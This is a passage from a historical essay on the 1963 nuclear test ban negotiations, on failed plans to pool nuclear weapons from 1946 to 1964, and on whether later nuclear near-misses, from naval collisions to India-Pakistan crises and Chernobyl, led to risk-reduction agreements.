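Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, who had been ambassador in Moscow during the Second World War. Harriman arrived on 14 July with Lord Hailsham, the British envoy, and they met Khrushchev the next afternoon. Khrushchev immediately withdrew the two or three inspections he had offered in December. According to Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev said that assurances that the West did not mean to spy reminded him of a cat that promised to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat,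 Khrushchev answered that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

Harriman and Hailsham said they preferred a comprehensive ban but would accept one in three environments as a first step. With underground tests excluded, each country could monitor the other with its own instruments, and neither had to admit foreign inspectors. The meeting settled the scope of the treaty. The Soviets then accepted the Western draft of August 1962 with two exceptions, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. They objected to a clause permitting nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, and to the terms on which a country could withdraw. On 17 July the Americans dropped the clause on peaceful explosions in return for a withdrawal clause.

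The wording of the withdrawal clause took several more days. Washington wanted it to mention nuclear explosions because it had China in mind. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused, perhaps because the phrase would suggest that Washington was pressing Moscow to deal with the Chinese bomb. His version allowed withdrawal in almost any "extraordinary circumstances". In guidance preserved in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Washington called this a "totally illusory arrangement" that the Senate would reject. The two sides compromised by requiring that the events be "related to the subject matter" of the treaty.

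Gromyko also kept pressing for the non-aggression pact. Harriman said the United States would have to consult its allies, and the Soviets finally agreed to sign without it. The three delegations initialled the treaty on 25 July, eleven days after Harriman arrived, and their countries' ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

### What the treaty bans and permits

Each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, at any place under its jurisdiction or control. Because the ban includes other nuclear explosions, a party cannot evade it by calling a weapon test a civil engineering project. Each party also promises not to encourage or take part in such explosions anywhere else, so it may not help another country test in the atmosphere.

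The treaty allows underground tests of any size, as long as the explosion does not cause radioactive debris to appear outside the territory of the state that conducts it. The parties also state their aim of ending all tests, including underground ones, but they set no date and accept no obligation to reach agreement.

The treaty provides for no inspections, monitoring posts or enforcement body. It does not limit how many weapons a country may build or restrict their use in war. Kennedy and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, worried that it might be read as restricting wartime use and wanted the Moscow record to make clear that it did not, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*.

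The treaty has no end date, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Any amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, so each of the three has a veto.

### Did the missile crisis cause it?

According to the JFK Library, the crisis persuaded both leaders that they had come dangerously close to nuclear war and must reduce tensions. Their letters support this. As the crisis ended, Khrushchev wrote that he wanted to continue exchanging views on banning nuclear weapons, and Kennedy replied that perhaps now, "as we step back from danger", they could make real progress. Within two months Khrushchev had again accepted the principle of inspection, after rejecting it for a year.

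But the inspections belonged to a comprehensive ban, and negotiations for one failed in the same way as before. Khrushchev had also made his December offer partly because he believed Dean had accepted two to four inspections. He continued to reject a partial ban until the late spring of 1963. When he accepted one in July, the draft under discussion was nearly a year old. The United States and Britain had presented it seven weeks before a U-2 photographed the missiles in Cuba. Anyone who attributes the treaty to the crisis must therefore explain why Khrushchev refused a partial ban for months afterward and then changed his mind.

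The Soviet quarrel with China best explains the timing. The two countries' Communist parties were openly quarrelling, and the Chinese envoy Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy while Harriman negotiated there. According to the State Department, Harriman reported on 18 July his theory that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty, so that China would be alone in refusing. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador at a reception that the treaty would be a way to "call [Beijing] to account" when China tested its first bomb.

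Kennedy worried about China too, and hoped a test ban would hold back new nuclear powers generally. He had warned in March 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. He told Harriman to ask about joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest and argued that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons. Khrushchev seems to have wanted to isolate Beijing politically, with little hope of stopping its bomb. In a University of Chicago thesis, Wang (2020) raises the question of whether Kennedy also meant to divide the two Communist powers, and notes that the treaty in effect made their quarrel worse.

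The historian Marc Trachtenberg puts Germany at the centre of his explanation. In *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975* (2010), he argues that Kennedy's most basic goal was a political understanding with Moscow in which each side respected the other's vital interests. Under it, the United States would accept the Soviet position in Eastern Europe and keep West Germany from becoming a nuclear power. A test ban that West Germany joined would serve that purpose, and according to the Wilson Center, the United States did compel it to join. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was bitter that Washington had not consulted him. Yet Khrushchev signed without the non-aggression pact or any written promise about West German weapons, so Germany was probably a reason for him to welcome the treaty but not a condition for signing it.

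Fallout explains why the treaty covers only some environments. The treaty bans the kinds of test that spread radioactive dust, and Khrushchev told Harriman that it would reassure the public that contamination of the air would stop. Protest does less to explain the date, because it had been strong since 1954 and had not prevented testing from resuming in 1961. In July 1961, twice as many Americans approved of new tests as opposed them, according to a Gallup poll.

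Both sides also had less to lose from a treaty after the huge test series of 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev told Harriman that there had been enough tests already and that both sides could go on building weapons. Kennedy thought so too. Glenn Seaborg, who succeeded McCone at the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded in his journal that on 9 July 1963 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs questioned the value of an atmospheric ban. Kennedy replied that the matter was settled and that "such a ban is to the advantage of the U.S."

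Mastny (2008) asks in the subtitle of *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* whether the treaty was "a missed opportunity for Détente", a lasting relaxation of the Cold War. Besides the test ban and the non-aggression pact, Khrushchev proposed to Harriman a freeze on military budgets and inspection posts at railway junctions, ports and airfields to guard against surprise attack. Harriman had instructions to keep the test ban separate from the pact and to obtain it first. The Western governments did little to find out whether the crisis had made Khrushchev ready for a wider settlement, although some of his proposals would have alarmed West Germany and he may have expected refusals.

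Most evidence of Khrushchev's motives consists of American guesses. On 30 July 1963 the CIA told the Joint Chiefs why it thought he had agreed to the treaty. Burr and Montford's summary of the briefing lists the spread of nuclear weapons, the quarrel with China and an easing of tensions in Europe that would allow cuts in Soviet defence spending, but not the missile crisis. The CIA could have missed a fear that Khrushchev expressed privately to Kennedy, and their correspondence suggests that the crisis drew both men into negotiations that their delegates had failed to finish. The crisis probably brought a treaty sooner, but the dispute over inspections, already four years old when the missiles reached Cuba, decided which tests the treaty would leave out.

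## What plans to pool nuclear weapons existed, and why did the crisis not revive them?

On 9 November 1962, twelve days after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles, the United States sent the UN General Assembly a plan for a world without national nuclear weapons, in which a United Nations force would keep the peace. The covering letter is in the United Nations' *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1962). American diplomats had first presented the plan that April, so the two governments already had a scheme for pooling military power when they chose a hotline and a partial test ban instead. American officials had proposed another pooling plan in 1946, when no other country had the bomb, and they were promoting a third among their allies while Harriman negotiated the test ban in Moscow.

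### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. To prepare the American position, the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official. Acheson recruited a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. The board included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

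Producing fuel for a power station requires the same mining and refining as producing material for a bomb, and much of the same later processing. If governments ran this industry themselves and merely promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. The consultants wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) that such inspection offered "no promise of adequate security".

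The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed to give all the dangerous work to a single international body, the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and operate the mines and refineries. It would also build and run the plants that produced bomb material, keep the stockpiles, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do the rest under licence, including most research, the production of medical isotopes and eventually the generation of electricity. This would make inspection much easier, because anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their reason.

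The consultants wanted the Authority to pool the materials and the technology, not to hold a stock of bombs. To deter cheating, they would have spread its plants around the world, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have plants to take over too. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study written for the US Congress, reports the board's estimate that it would take about a year to turn a seized plant into a serious atomic threat. The other members could use that year to go to war or arm themselves.

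Some of the technical assumptions were weak. The consultants expected the Authority to lease out "denatured" fuel, contaminated so that it could run a reactor but would be very hard to use in a bomb. Wu notes that 25 years later nobody had demonstrated this in practice. Prospectors also found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946. Once the Authority discovered these problems, it would have had to take over more of the industry than the consultants had told governments to expect.

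### Who would go first

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did so on 14 June 1946 in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority but replaced international ownership of raw materials with a looser "dominion" after mining companies objected. He also added swift and certain penalties for any government that built a bomb or seized one of the Authority's plants. Arguing that "the bomb does not wait upon debate," he proposed that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto these penalties.

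Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the punishments as unworkable. Wu recounts that the United States had insisted on a veto when the United Nations was founded because the administration would not let other countries send American troops to war. Removing the veto would have added little protection. If a great power seized a plant and began making bombs, its rivals would have had to decide whether to fight, and a UN vote would not have made that decision much easier. But the proposal to remove it gave Soviet diplomats a good reason to object without discussing inspection.

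A harder problem was whether disarmament or control should come first. Baruch offered that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a control system was working and the punishments were in place, but he gave no date. Truman told him in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate, had proposed on 19 June that governments first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and then establish a system of control.

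Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their only bombs before they had any way to check what Soviet scientists were doing. The Americans also had a particular reason to keep their bombs, because they had discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946 while the Soviet Union kept large armies in Europe. Vannevar Bush, a scientist on Acheson's committee, argued that giving up the atomic monopoly in a single step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior.

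Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because foreigners would manage part of Soviet industry. Moscow made a small concession on inspection. Documents from Stalin's papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested in November 1946 that the Soviet Union propose special inspection bodies, and that Stalin agreed two days later. But the detailed Soviet proposals that followed provided only for periodic visits to declared plants and barely addressed hidden ones. On 31 December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the vote had no effect. Talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

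Wu faults the Americans for designing a workable system without giving much thought to whether Moscow could accept it. She mentions the argument that American recognition of Soviet control over Eastern Europe might have won a concession on inspectors. That is doubtful. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, which fits Gromyko's statement forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The plan probably would have failed even without Baruch's changes.

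### General and complete disarmament

Khrushchev proposed in 1959 that all countries abolish their armed forces within four years. He called this "general and complete disarmament", and within two years the Americans had adopted the phrase too. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, met in Washington in June 1961, in Moscow in July and in New York in September to agree on principles for negotiating it, according to the joint statement circulated by the United Nations (1961). On 27 July Khrushchev complained to McCloy that Kennedy's speech on Berlin two days earlier had amounted to an ultimatum, according to the Soviet record, *Problems of Disarmament* (1961). The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing between the Moscow and New York rounds.

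The principles nevertheless appeared on 20 September. The London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal's *McCloy-Zorin Accords* (1961) begins with the goal of a world in which war is "no longer an instrument for settling" international problems. NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks* reported that the two governments also admitted they could not agree on how to resume disarmament talks or who should take part. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told McGeorge Bundy that the statement was "not a disarmament agreement or plan", according to a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*.

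To reach agreement with Zorin, McCloy had dropped a sentence saying that inspectors should check the weapons a country kept as well as those it destroyed. He put the American view in a separate letter, and Zorin replied that such inspections would amount to espionage. Without them, inspectors could watch a hundred missiles being cut up without knowing whether another hundred remained.

In the spring of 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union each took a detailed draft disarmament plan to Geneva. *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962), published by the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sets out the American plan in three stages. In the first three years, the two countries would each cut every major type of weapon by 30 per cent and stop producing material for bombs. In the next three they would halve what was left. In a final stage of unspecified length, all countries would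 give up everything except the light forces and non-nuclear arms they needed to keep order at home.

Meanwhile a UN Peace Force, with soldiers supplied by member states, would grow until it could keep the peace in a disarmed world. *Freedom From War* (1961), the earlier American programme on which the outline built, had called for disbanding all national forces except those needed for internal order and for the UN force. This went further than the plan of 1946, which did not cover conventional forces. But the Americans did not specify what weapons the Peace Force would carry, beyond "agreed types", and they left the parties to examine how to eliminate nuclear stockpiles during the first stage.

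As in 1946, the two drafts differed most over the order of the cuts. The American percentages would have preserved the American lead. If the number of warheads that each side could launch on command in October 1962 had fallen in proportion to the cuts, the Americans would still have had about 1,225 after six years and the Soviets 105 to 175. The Soviet draft would have abolished foreign bases and all missiles, bombers and other means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage. That would have removed the American advantage at once and left large Soviet armies next to Western Europe. In September 1962 Gromyko offered to let each side keep a small number of missiles for longer, but the Americans still thought the early cuts too sudden.

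The two governments also disagreed over who would command the Peace Force. The Soviet draft put it under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and divided its command among Western, communist and neutral states. The Americans wanted a force that no single country could stop from acting.

The American drafters tried to design inspections that would ease Soviet fears of spying. Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare how many weapons were in each one, without giving their locations. Other countries would then choose a few zones for inspection. Because a government could not know which zones they would pick, a false declaration about any zone would carry some risk of detection. Inspectors would reach the whole country only at the end of disarmament, when there was little left to hide. The plan still required "unrestricted access without veto" to wherever inspectors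 needed to go.

The talks stalled repeatedly because nuclear and conventional weapons were entangled, according to *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*, a short history by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Neither government withdrew its plan. The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Outline of basic provisions of a treaty on general and complete disarmament* (1965) includes amendments dated 14 August 1963, nine days after the test ban was signed in Moscow. In his speech at American University that June, Kennedy had called general and complete disarmament America's main long-range interest at Geneva. By 1967 the goal survived as a phrase in the preamble to the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty.

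### A fleet for the allies

The Multilateral Force came closer to being built. By the late 1950s Soviet missiles could threaten American cities, and European governments wondered whether the United States would still use nuclear weapons to defend them. American officials also worried that West Germany might eventually want a bomb of its own. In December 1960 Christian Herter, Eisenhower's last Secretary of State, suggested that NATO might acquire a missile force under joint control. Kennedy took up the idea in Ottawa the following May, on condition that the allies first strengthened their conventional forces.

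During the missile crisis, American officials discussed offering Turkey and Italy a place in such a force to replace their Jupiter missiles. By early 1963 they had a detailed plan for 25 surface ships, each carrying eight Polaris missiles. The participating countries would own the fleet together, and sailors from at least three of them would serve on every ship so that no single government could order a ship home.

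Firing the missiles would have required American consent and, under Washington's proposal to its allies, that of the other main participants. Each of them would therefore have been able to block a launch but not order one. This did little to reassure Europeans who feared that Washington would hold back in a war. Some American officials hinted that a politically united Europe might one day take over the fleet without an American veto, which made the idea more attractive in Bonn and more alarming in Moscow.

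Soviet diplomats objected that the fleet would bring West Germans close to nuclear weapons less than twenty years after the Second World War, and they did not trust the American veto to last. American officials replied that the fleet would give West Germany a reason not to build its own bomb. Both arguments were plausible, but the hints that Europeans might take over the fleet weakened the American one.

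The allies were also reluctant to give up control. In December 1962, less than two months after the crisis, Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau and arranged to buy Polaris missiles for British submarines. He agreed to assign the submarines to NATO but kept the right to use them independently when Britain's supreme national interests were at stake. President Charles de Gaulle of France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, rejected a similar offer in January and continued building a national force.

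West Germany remained the most enthusiastic participant. An American destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, sailed with a crew from seven countries to show that the idea could work. But Britain's new Labour government proposed a different scheme in late 1964, several other allies hesitated, and Congress was sceptical. In December President Lyndon Johnson told his officials to stop pressing the allies. The United States later gave up the fleet, partly because the Soviet Union would not agree to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while the plan was still under consideration.

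Even a successful Multilateral Force would have pooled weapons only among allies. It would not have reduced the danger seen in October 1962, because American and Soviet commanders would still have faced each other as they had off Cuba, with 200 more missiles on the Western side. The proposal also made an agreement with Moscow harder to reach.

### What had changed since 1946

In the middle of 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. A control authority would mainly have had to stop new ones from being made. By 1962 it would also have had to find the existing ones, and the two sides had more than 28,000 warheads. If each government had hidden one per cent of its stockpile, the Americans would have kept about 255 and the Soviets about 33. In a disarmed world either number would have been enough for blackmail. The Soviet government had conceded in 1955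 that inspection could not reliably uncover weapons made in the past.

Strategists had meanwhile come to see large arsenals as protection. The United States was putting missiles in submarines and underground silos, where they could survive a surprise attack, as Schelling had urged. A leader who accepted his reasoning would see pooling as giving up a protection that seemed to work for one that nobody had tested. In 1946 Bush could treat the American monopoly as a temporary advantage to trade for safety, but by 1963 many officials thought the weapons themselves kept the country safe.

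Disarmament also required the agreement of France and China, whereas Harriman and Khrushchev could conclude a test ban without them. The second stage of the American outline could begin only when every militarily significant country had joined. France was refusing even to take its seat on the Geneva committee. China was not on the committee, had no seat at the United Nations because Taiwan held it, and was preparing its first nuclear test.

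Public support for world government had faded too. In 1949 more than a hundred members of the US House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy, had sponsored a resolution to develop the United Nations into a world federation. The Korean War, which began the next year, made the idea look naive and sometimes disloyal, and the movement lost most of its members. A few Americans still saw the Cuban crisis as a reason for world government, but there was no longer a mass movement to take up the argument. A discussion book by Van Slyck, which Senator Hubert Humphrey praised, opens with the missile crisis and then describes a model of a world "peace system".

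The two governments drew other lessons. The Pentagon credited American firmness. Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader that they had been on the verge of war, but in the same conversation he said, "I am of the opinion that we won," according to the National Security Archive. He thought he had shown the Americans that Soviet missiles were as strong as theirs. The Archive notes that none of the American, Soviet or Cuban assessments from the time addressed the danger of using nuclear weapons as a political tool. Both governments feared war, but each also believed that its weapons had helped it get what it wanted.

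These changes made pooling harder, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the idea had already failed in 1946, when there was only one small arsenal, a popular movement supported pooling and the bombing of Hiroshima was recent. The crisis did not remove the old obstacles. Neither side would disarm first, and Moscow would not let foreign officials move freely around the country. By July 1963 Khrushchev had withdrawn even his offer of two or three test-ban inspections a year. Pooling would have required a permanent international staff with access to mines, factories and military bases across the Soviet Union.

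In his letter of 28 October welcoming the withdrawal of the missiles, Kennedy proposed to give priority to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and banning tests, and to work on wider disarmament as well. Six weeks later his negotiators offered the hotline on its own and left the Peace Force in the disarmament plan.

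## Which other near-misses were followed by agreements, and which were not?

Two agreements followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, but that could be a coincidence. The table lists eleven later near-misses: five between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, five between India and Pakistan, and one between the United States and China. It omits the missile crisis because the case that suggested the pattern cannot also test it. An agreement counts if the same rivals made it within five years of the end of the event and it dealt with the kind of danger the event had exposed. Ceasefires do not count because they only end the fighting. The last row, the Chernobyl nuclear accident, is a civil comparison and is excluded from the counts.

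| Event | Agreement within five years | Step on the scale | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-American naval collisions, 1967–68 | Accidents Measures, 1971; Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Communication; partial limit | None for 1971, good for 1972 |
| Nuclear alert in the Arab-Israeli war, 1973 | None | – | – |
| American false alarms, 1979–80 | Hotline upgrade, 1984 | Communication | Circumstantial |
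| War scare, 1983 | Several, including the missile treaty of 1987 and launch notification in 1988 | Communication to reductions | Disputed |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Statement on sharing warning data, 1998 | Communication | Good |
| Brasstacks, India and Pakistan, 1986–87 | Ban on attacking nuclear sites, 1988; rules on airspace and exercises, 1991 | Partial limit; communication | Good for 1991 |
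| Kargil, India and Pakistan, 1999 | None | – | – |
| India-Pakistan standoff, 2001–02 | Missile-test notices, 2005; nuclear accidents, 2007 | Communication | Weak: promised in early 1999 |
| Collision of a US EP-3 and a Chinese fighter, 2001 | None | – | – |
| Stray Indian missile, 2022 | None by May 2026 | – | Window open |
| India-Pakistan fighting, May 2025 | None by May 2026 | – | Window open |
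| *Chernobyl accident, 1986* | *Notification and assistance conventions, 1986* | *Communication* | *Good* |

At least five years have passed since nine of the eleven near-misses, and an agreement followed six of those nine. There is good evidence linking the near-miss to the agreement in three cases: the naval collisions, the Norwegian rocket and Brasstacks. Only the 1983 scare preceded a cut in weapons, and historians dispute how much it contributed to the cut. None of the eleven led to pooling.

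The table could easily mislead readers about the American false alarms. In 1979 a training tape made American warning computers display a Soviet missile attack, and in 1980 a faulty chip did much the same. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to upgrade the hotline four years later. *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a history of missile-launch notices (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), reports that Congress had ordered the Pentagon in 1982 to suggest ways of reducing the risk of nuclear war, including better hotlines. The false alarms may have encouraged Congress, but the sequence of dates does not prove it.

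### Collisions at sea

In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy began to operate far from home. Its ships aimed weapons at American aircraft carriers, fired flares and blinded crews with searchlights, while American jets flew low over Soviet merchant ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later commanded the US Navy, called this "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken."

On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer and the American destroyer *Walker* collided in the Sea of Japan, and the next day another Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker*. Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader, suggested that the government consider letting the Navy open fire in such cases. In April 1968 President Johnson's administration proposed talks instead. The following month a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low near the American carrier *Essex* off Norway. Moscow still did not take up the offer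 until November 1970.

In *Conflict and Cooperation* (Naval History and Heritage Command, 1996), the historian David Winkler examines the delay. He gives weight to a Soviet captain's 1971 remark to an American delegate that the Soviet navy had put officers in their early thirties in command of its new missile ships, and worried that some lacked the maturity and skill to avoid an accident. Winkler also thinks that Moscow wanted to protect its growing merchant fleet, and that the Soviet navy valued the prestige of dealing with the Americans as an equal. An American diplomat suspected a connection between Moscow's acceptance and a collision the evening before, in which a Soviet destroyer hit the British carrier *Ark Royal* and some of the destroyer's crew died. Winkler rejects this, arguing that no bureaucracy reacts that quickly.

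The collisions therefore explain the American offer better than the Soviet acceptance. The two navies negotiated in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. The Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' forces, and the Americans refused, partly because it would have hampered their intelligence gathering. Sonnenfeldt (1971) reported in a White House memorandum, *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, that the Soviets would probably withhold final approval until Washington also discussed encounters between aircraft. The Soviets eventually signed without a fixed minimum distance.

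The Incidents at Sea agreement of 25 May 1972 forbids each side to simulate attacks on the other's ships, shine lights at their bridges or interfere with their formations. Ships on surveillance must keep a safe distance, and aircraft may not perform aerobatics over the other side's vessels. Each side normally gives three to five days' warning of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement counts as a partial limit, but a very light one, because, as FAS points out, it does not affect the size or weaponry of either navy.

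Under the agreement, naval attachés pass on complaints, and the American and Soviet navies meet every year to review them. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, reports that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first ten years. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the Americans and Japanese searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped. Better relations in the 1970s probably account for some of the decline in incidents. But in 1985, after several years of renewed hostility, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were still far less frequent than in the 1960s.

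### Warnings of missile launches

The 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the American-Soviet negotiations over long-range missiles. In *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, recorded that in April 1970 his Soviet counterpart raised the dangers of an accidental launch and of a "provocative attack by a third party". The Soviets suggested limits on where missile submarines could patrol. The Americans preferred an exchange of information, and the two sides mostly adopted that approach.

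Each government promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each also promised to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and about unidentified objects on its warning systems if they could create a risk of war. They agreed to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. The U.S. Department of State's history of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* mentions a general worry about malfunctions and human error, but no collision or false alarm.

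The duty to announce launches left large gaps. It did not cover missiles fired across the Soviet Union, or out to sea away from the United States. The Incidents at Sea agreement required each side to warn ships and aircraft about dangerous areas, but not to disclose that the danger was a missile. SALT II, a later treaty on long-range weapons, would have covered more launches, but the United States never ratified it. In 1982 President Reagan proposed that each side announce every test of a long-range missile. At the time, Moscow would consider such measures only as part of a full arms treaty.

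By 1988 both sides had put nearly identical wording for one provision into the draft Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which was meant to cut long-range weapons and was still far from complete. In mid-May the Americans suggested signing that provision separately. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviets accepted on Sunday 29 May and handed over a draft very similar to the American one. The foreign ministers signed the agreement on 31 May.

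The U.S. Department of State's narrative of the 1988 *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* names no near-miss as the cause. The agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land. A notice remains valid for four days, so a short delay does not require a new one. For a submarine launch, the state need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, to avoid giving away the submarine's position. The notices travel between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which the two governments had agreed to set up in 1987.

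The 1988 agreement has outlasted most of the treaties around it. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Neither government has accused the other of stopping launch notices, so Alberque and colleagues infer that the notices continue. In November 2024 Russia notified the United States before firing an Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the Oreshnik's range is too short for the agreement to cover it.

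### India and Pakistan

Brasstacks was an Indian military exercise in the winter of 1986–87 that put more than 500,000 troops in the field and alarmed Pakistan. In December 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and to exchange a list of their locations every year. They made the first exchange in 1992 and have continued through every crisis since. In April 1991, after another confrontation over Kashmir, they signed agreements on airspace violations and on advance notice of military exercises. Alberque and colleagues attribute the 1991 agreements to the two crises. The content of the agreements fits this explanation, because Brasstacks had been dangerous because India did not adequately explain such a large exercise.

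India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. At Lahore in February 1999 they promised to negotiate a better hotline, advance notice of missile tests and an agreement on nuclear accidents. Within months they were fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir. In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, and the two armies faced each other along the border for about ten months. The two governments signed the missile-test agreement in 2005 and the nuclear-accident agreement in 2007. The standoff may have made these agreements seem more urgent, but the governments had chosen the subjects before either confrontation began. Kargil and the standoff may just as easily have delayed the agreements.

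The 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan requires each country to give at least three days' notice before the start of a five-day period in which it plans to test a ballistic missile. Test missiles may not cross the border or fly within 40 kilometres of it. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. India had several hotlines to Pakistan but used none of them to give a warning, and it publicly acknowledged the accident two days later. Extending the notice rule to cruise missiles would not have helped much, because nobody gives advance notice of an accident, but a prompt call on one of the hotlines would have.

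When India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, their directors of military operations spoke by telephone and agreed to stop. The line between their offices, set up in 1971 after an earlier war, helped end the fighting, but the two governments have not yet made a new agreement to prevent another conflict.

### The United States and China

When American and Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in April 2001, the two countries already had an agreement on safety at sea, signed in January 1998, that required little more than an annual meeting. The collision did not lead the two governments to strengthen it within five years. A telephone link between their defence ministries came almost seven years after the collision, and rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft followed only in 2014 and 2015.

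China had resisted a copy of the Soviet-American naval agreement, arguing that it implied a hostile relationship. The 2014 and 2015 texts are not binding, but they forbid similar behaviour and set up similar signals. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that a new incidents-at-sea treaty is hardly necessary, because existing US-China understandings already contain the mechanisms that made the earlier agreement work. Those understandings have worked less well in practice. When the United States tried to invoke the rules in the South China Sea, China answered that they did not apply in waters over which it claims sovereignty, where most of the dangerous encounters happen. China also suspends military contacts over unrelated disputes, and in August 2022 it broke off nearly all of them.

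Soviet and American admirals both wanted fewer collisions, but the US Department of Defense concluded that Beijing uses military contacts to reward or punish Washington. If that is right, another collision with China would more likely interrupt the talks than improve the rules.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months governments had completed two binding conventions. One requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident that may affect them, and the other provides for help in an emergency.

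The Option Space, a newsletter on international cooperation over AI, compares this with two accidents that led to no treaty. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation, and other governments treated it as an American problem. The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. The newsletter's explanation is that Chernobyl did obvious harm across borders, nobody could doubt where the fallout came from, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both Cold War blocs trusted. Another reason is that governments had already filled the most obvious legal gap before Fukushima by agreeing to a duty to warn their neighbours.

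Most military near-misses lack these advantages. They leave no contamination for a foreign laboratory to find, and the states involved may deny that anything happened. Yet even after a real disaster spread radiation across Europe, the conventions covered only communication and assistance. They did not limit the kinds of reactor a country could build or give foreign inspectors the right to close one.

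### Agreements without a near-miss

Saradzhyan, Alberque and colleagues list the agreements that Washington and Moscow made to reduce the risk of war, of which eight date from 1963 to 1988, including the two upgrades of the hotline. The 1963 hotline followed the Cuban crisis, and the 1972 naval agreement followed the collisions. The risk reduction centres are less closely connected to near-misses. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) that several close calls over the preceding decades shaped them.

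No particular near-miss is known to have led to the other five agreements, which are the 1971 accidents agreement, the hotline upgrades of 1971 and 1984, the 1973 agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War and the 1988 launch-notification agreement. The two governments promised in the 1973 agreement to consult urgently whenever a nuclear conflict seemed possible. Four months later, both had nuclear forces on alert over the Arab-Israeli war.

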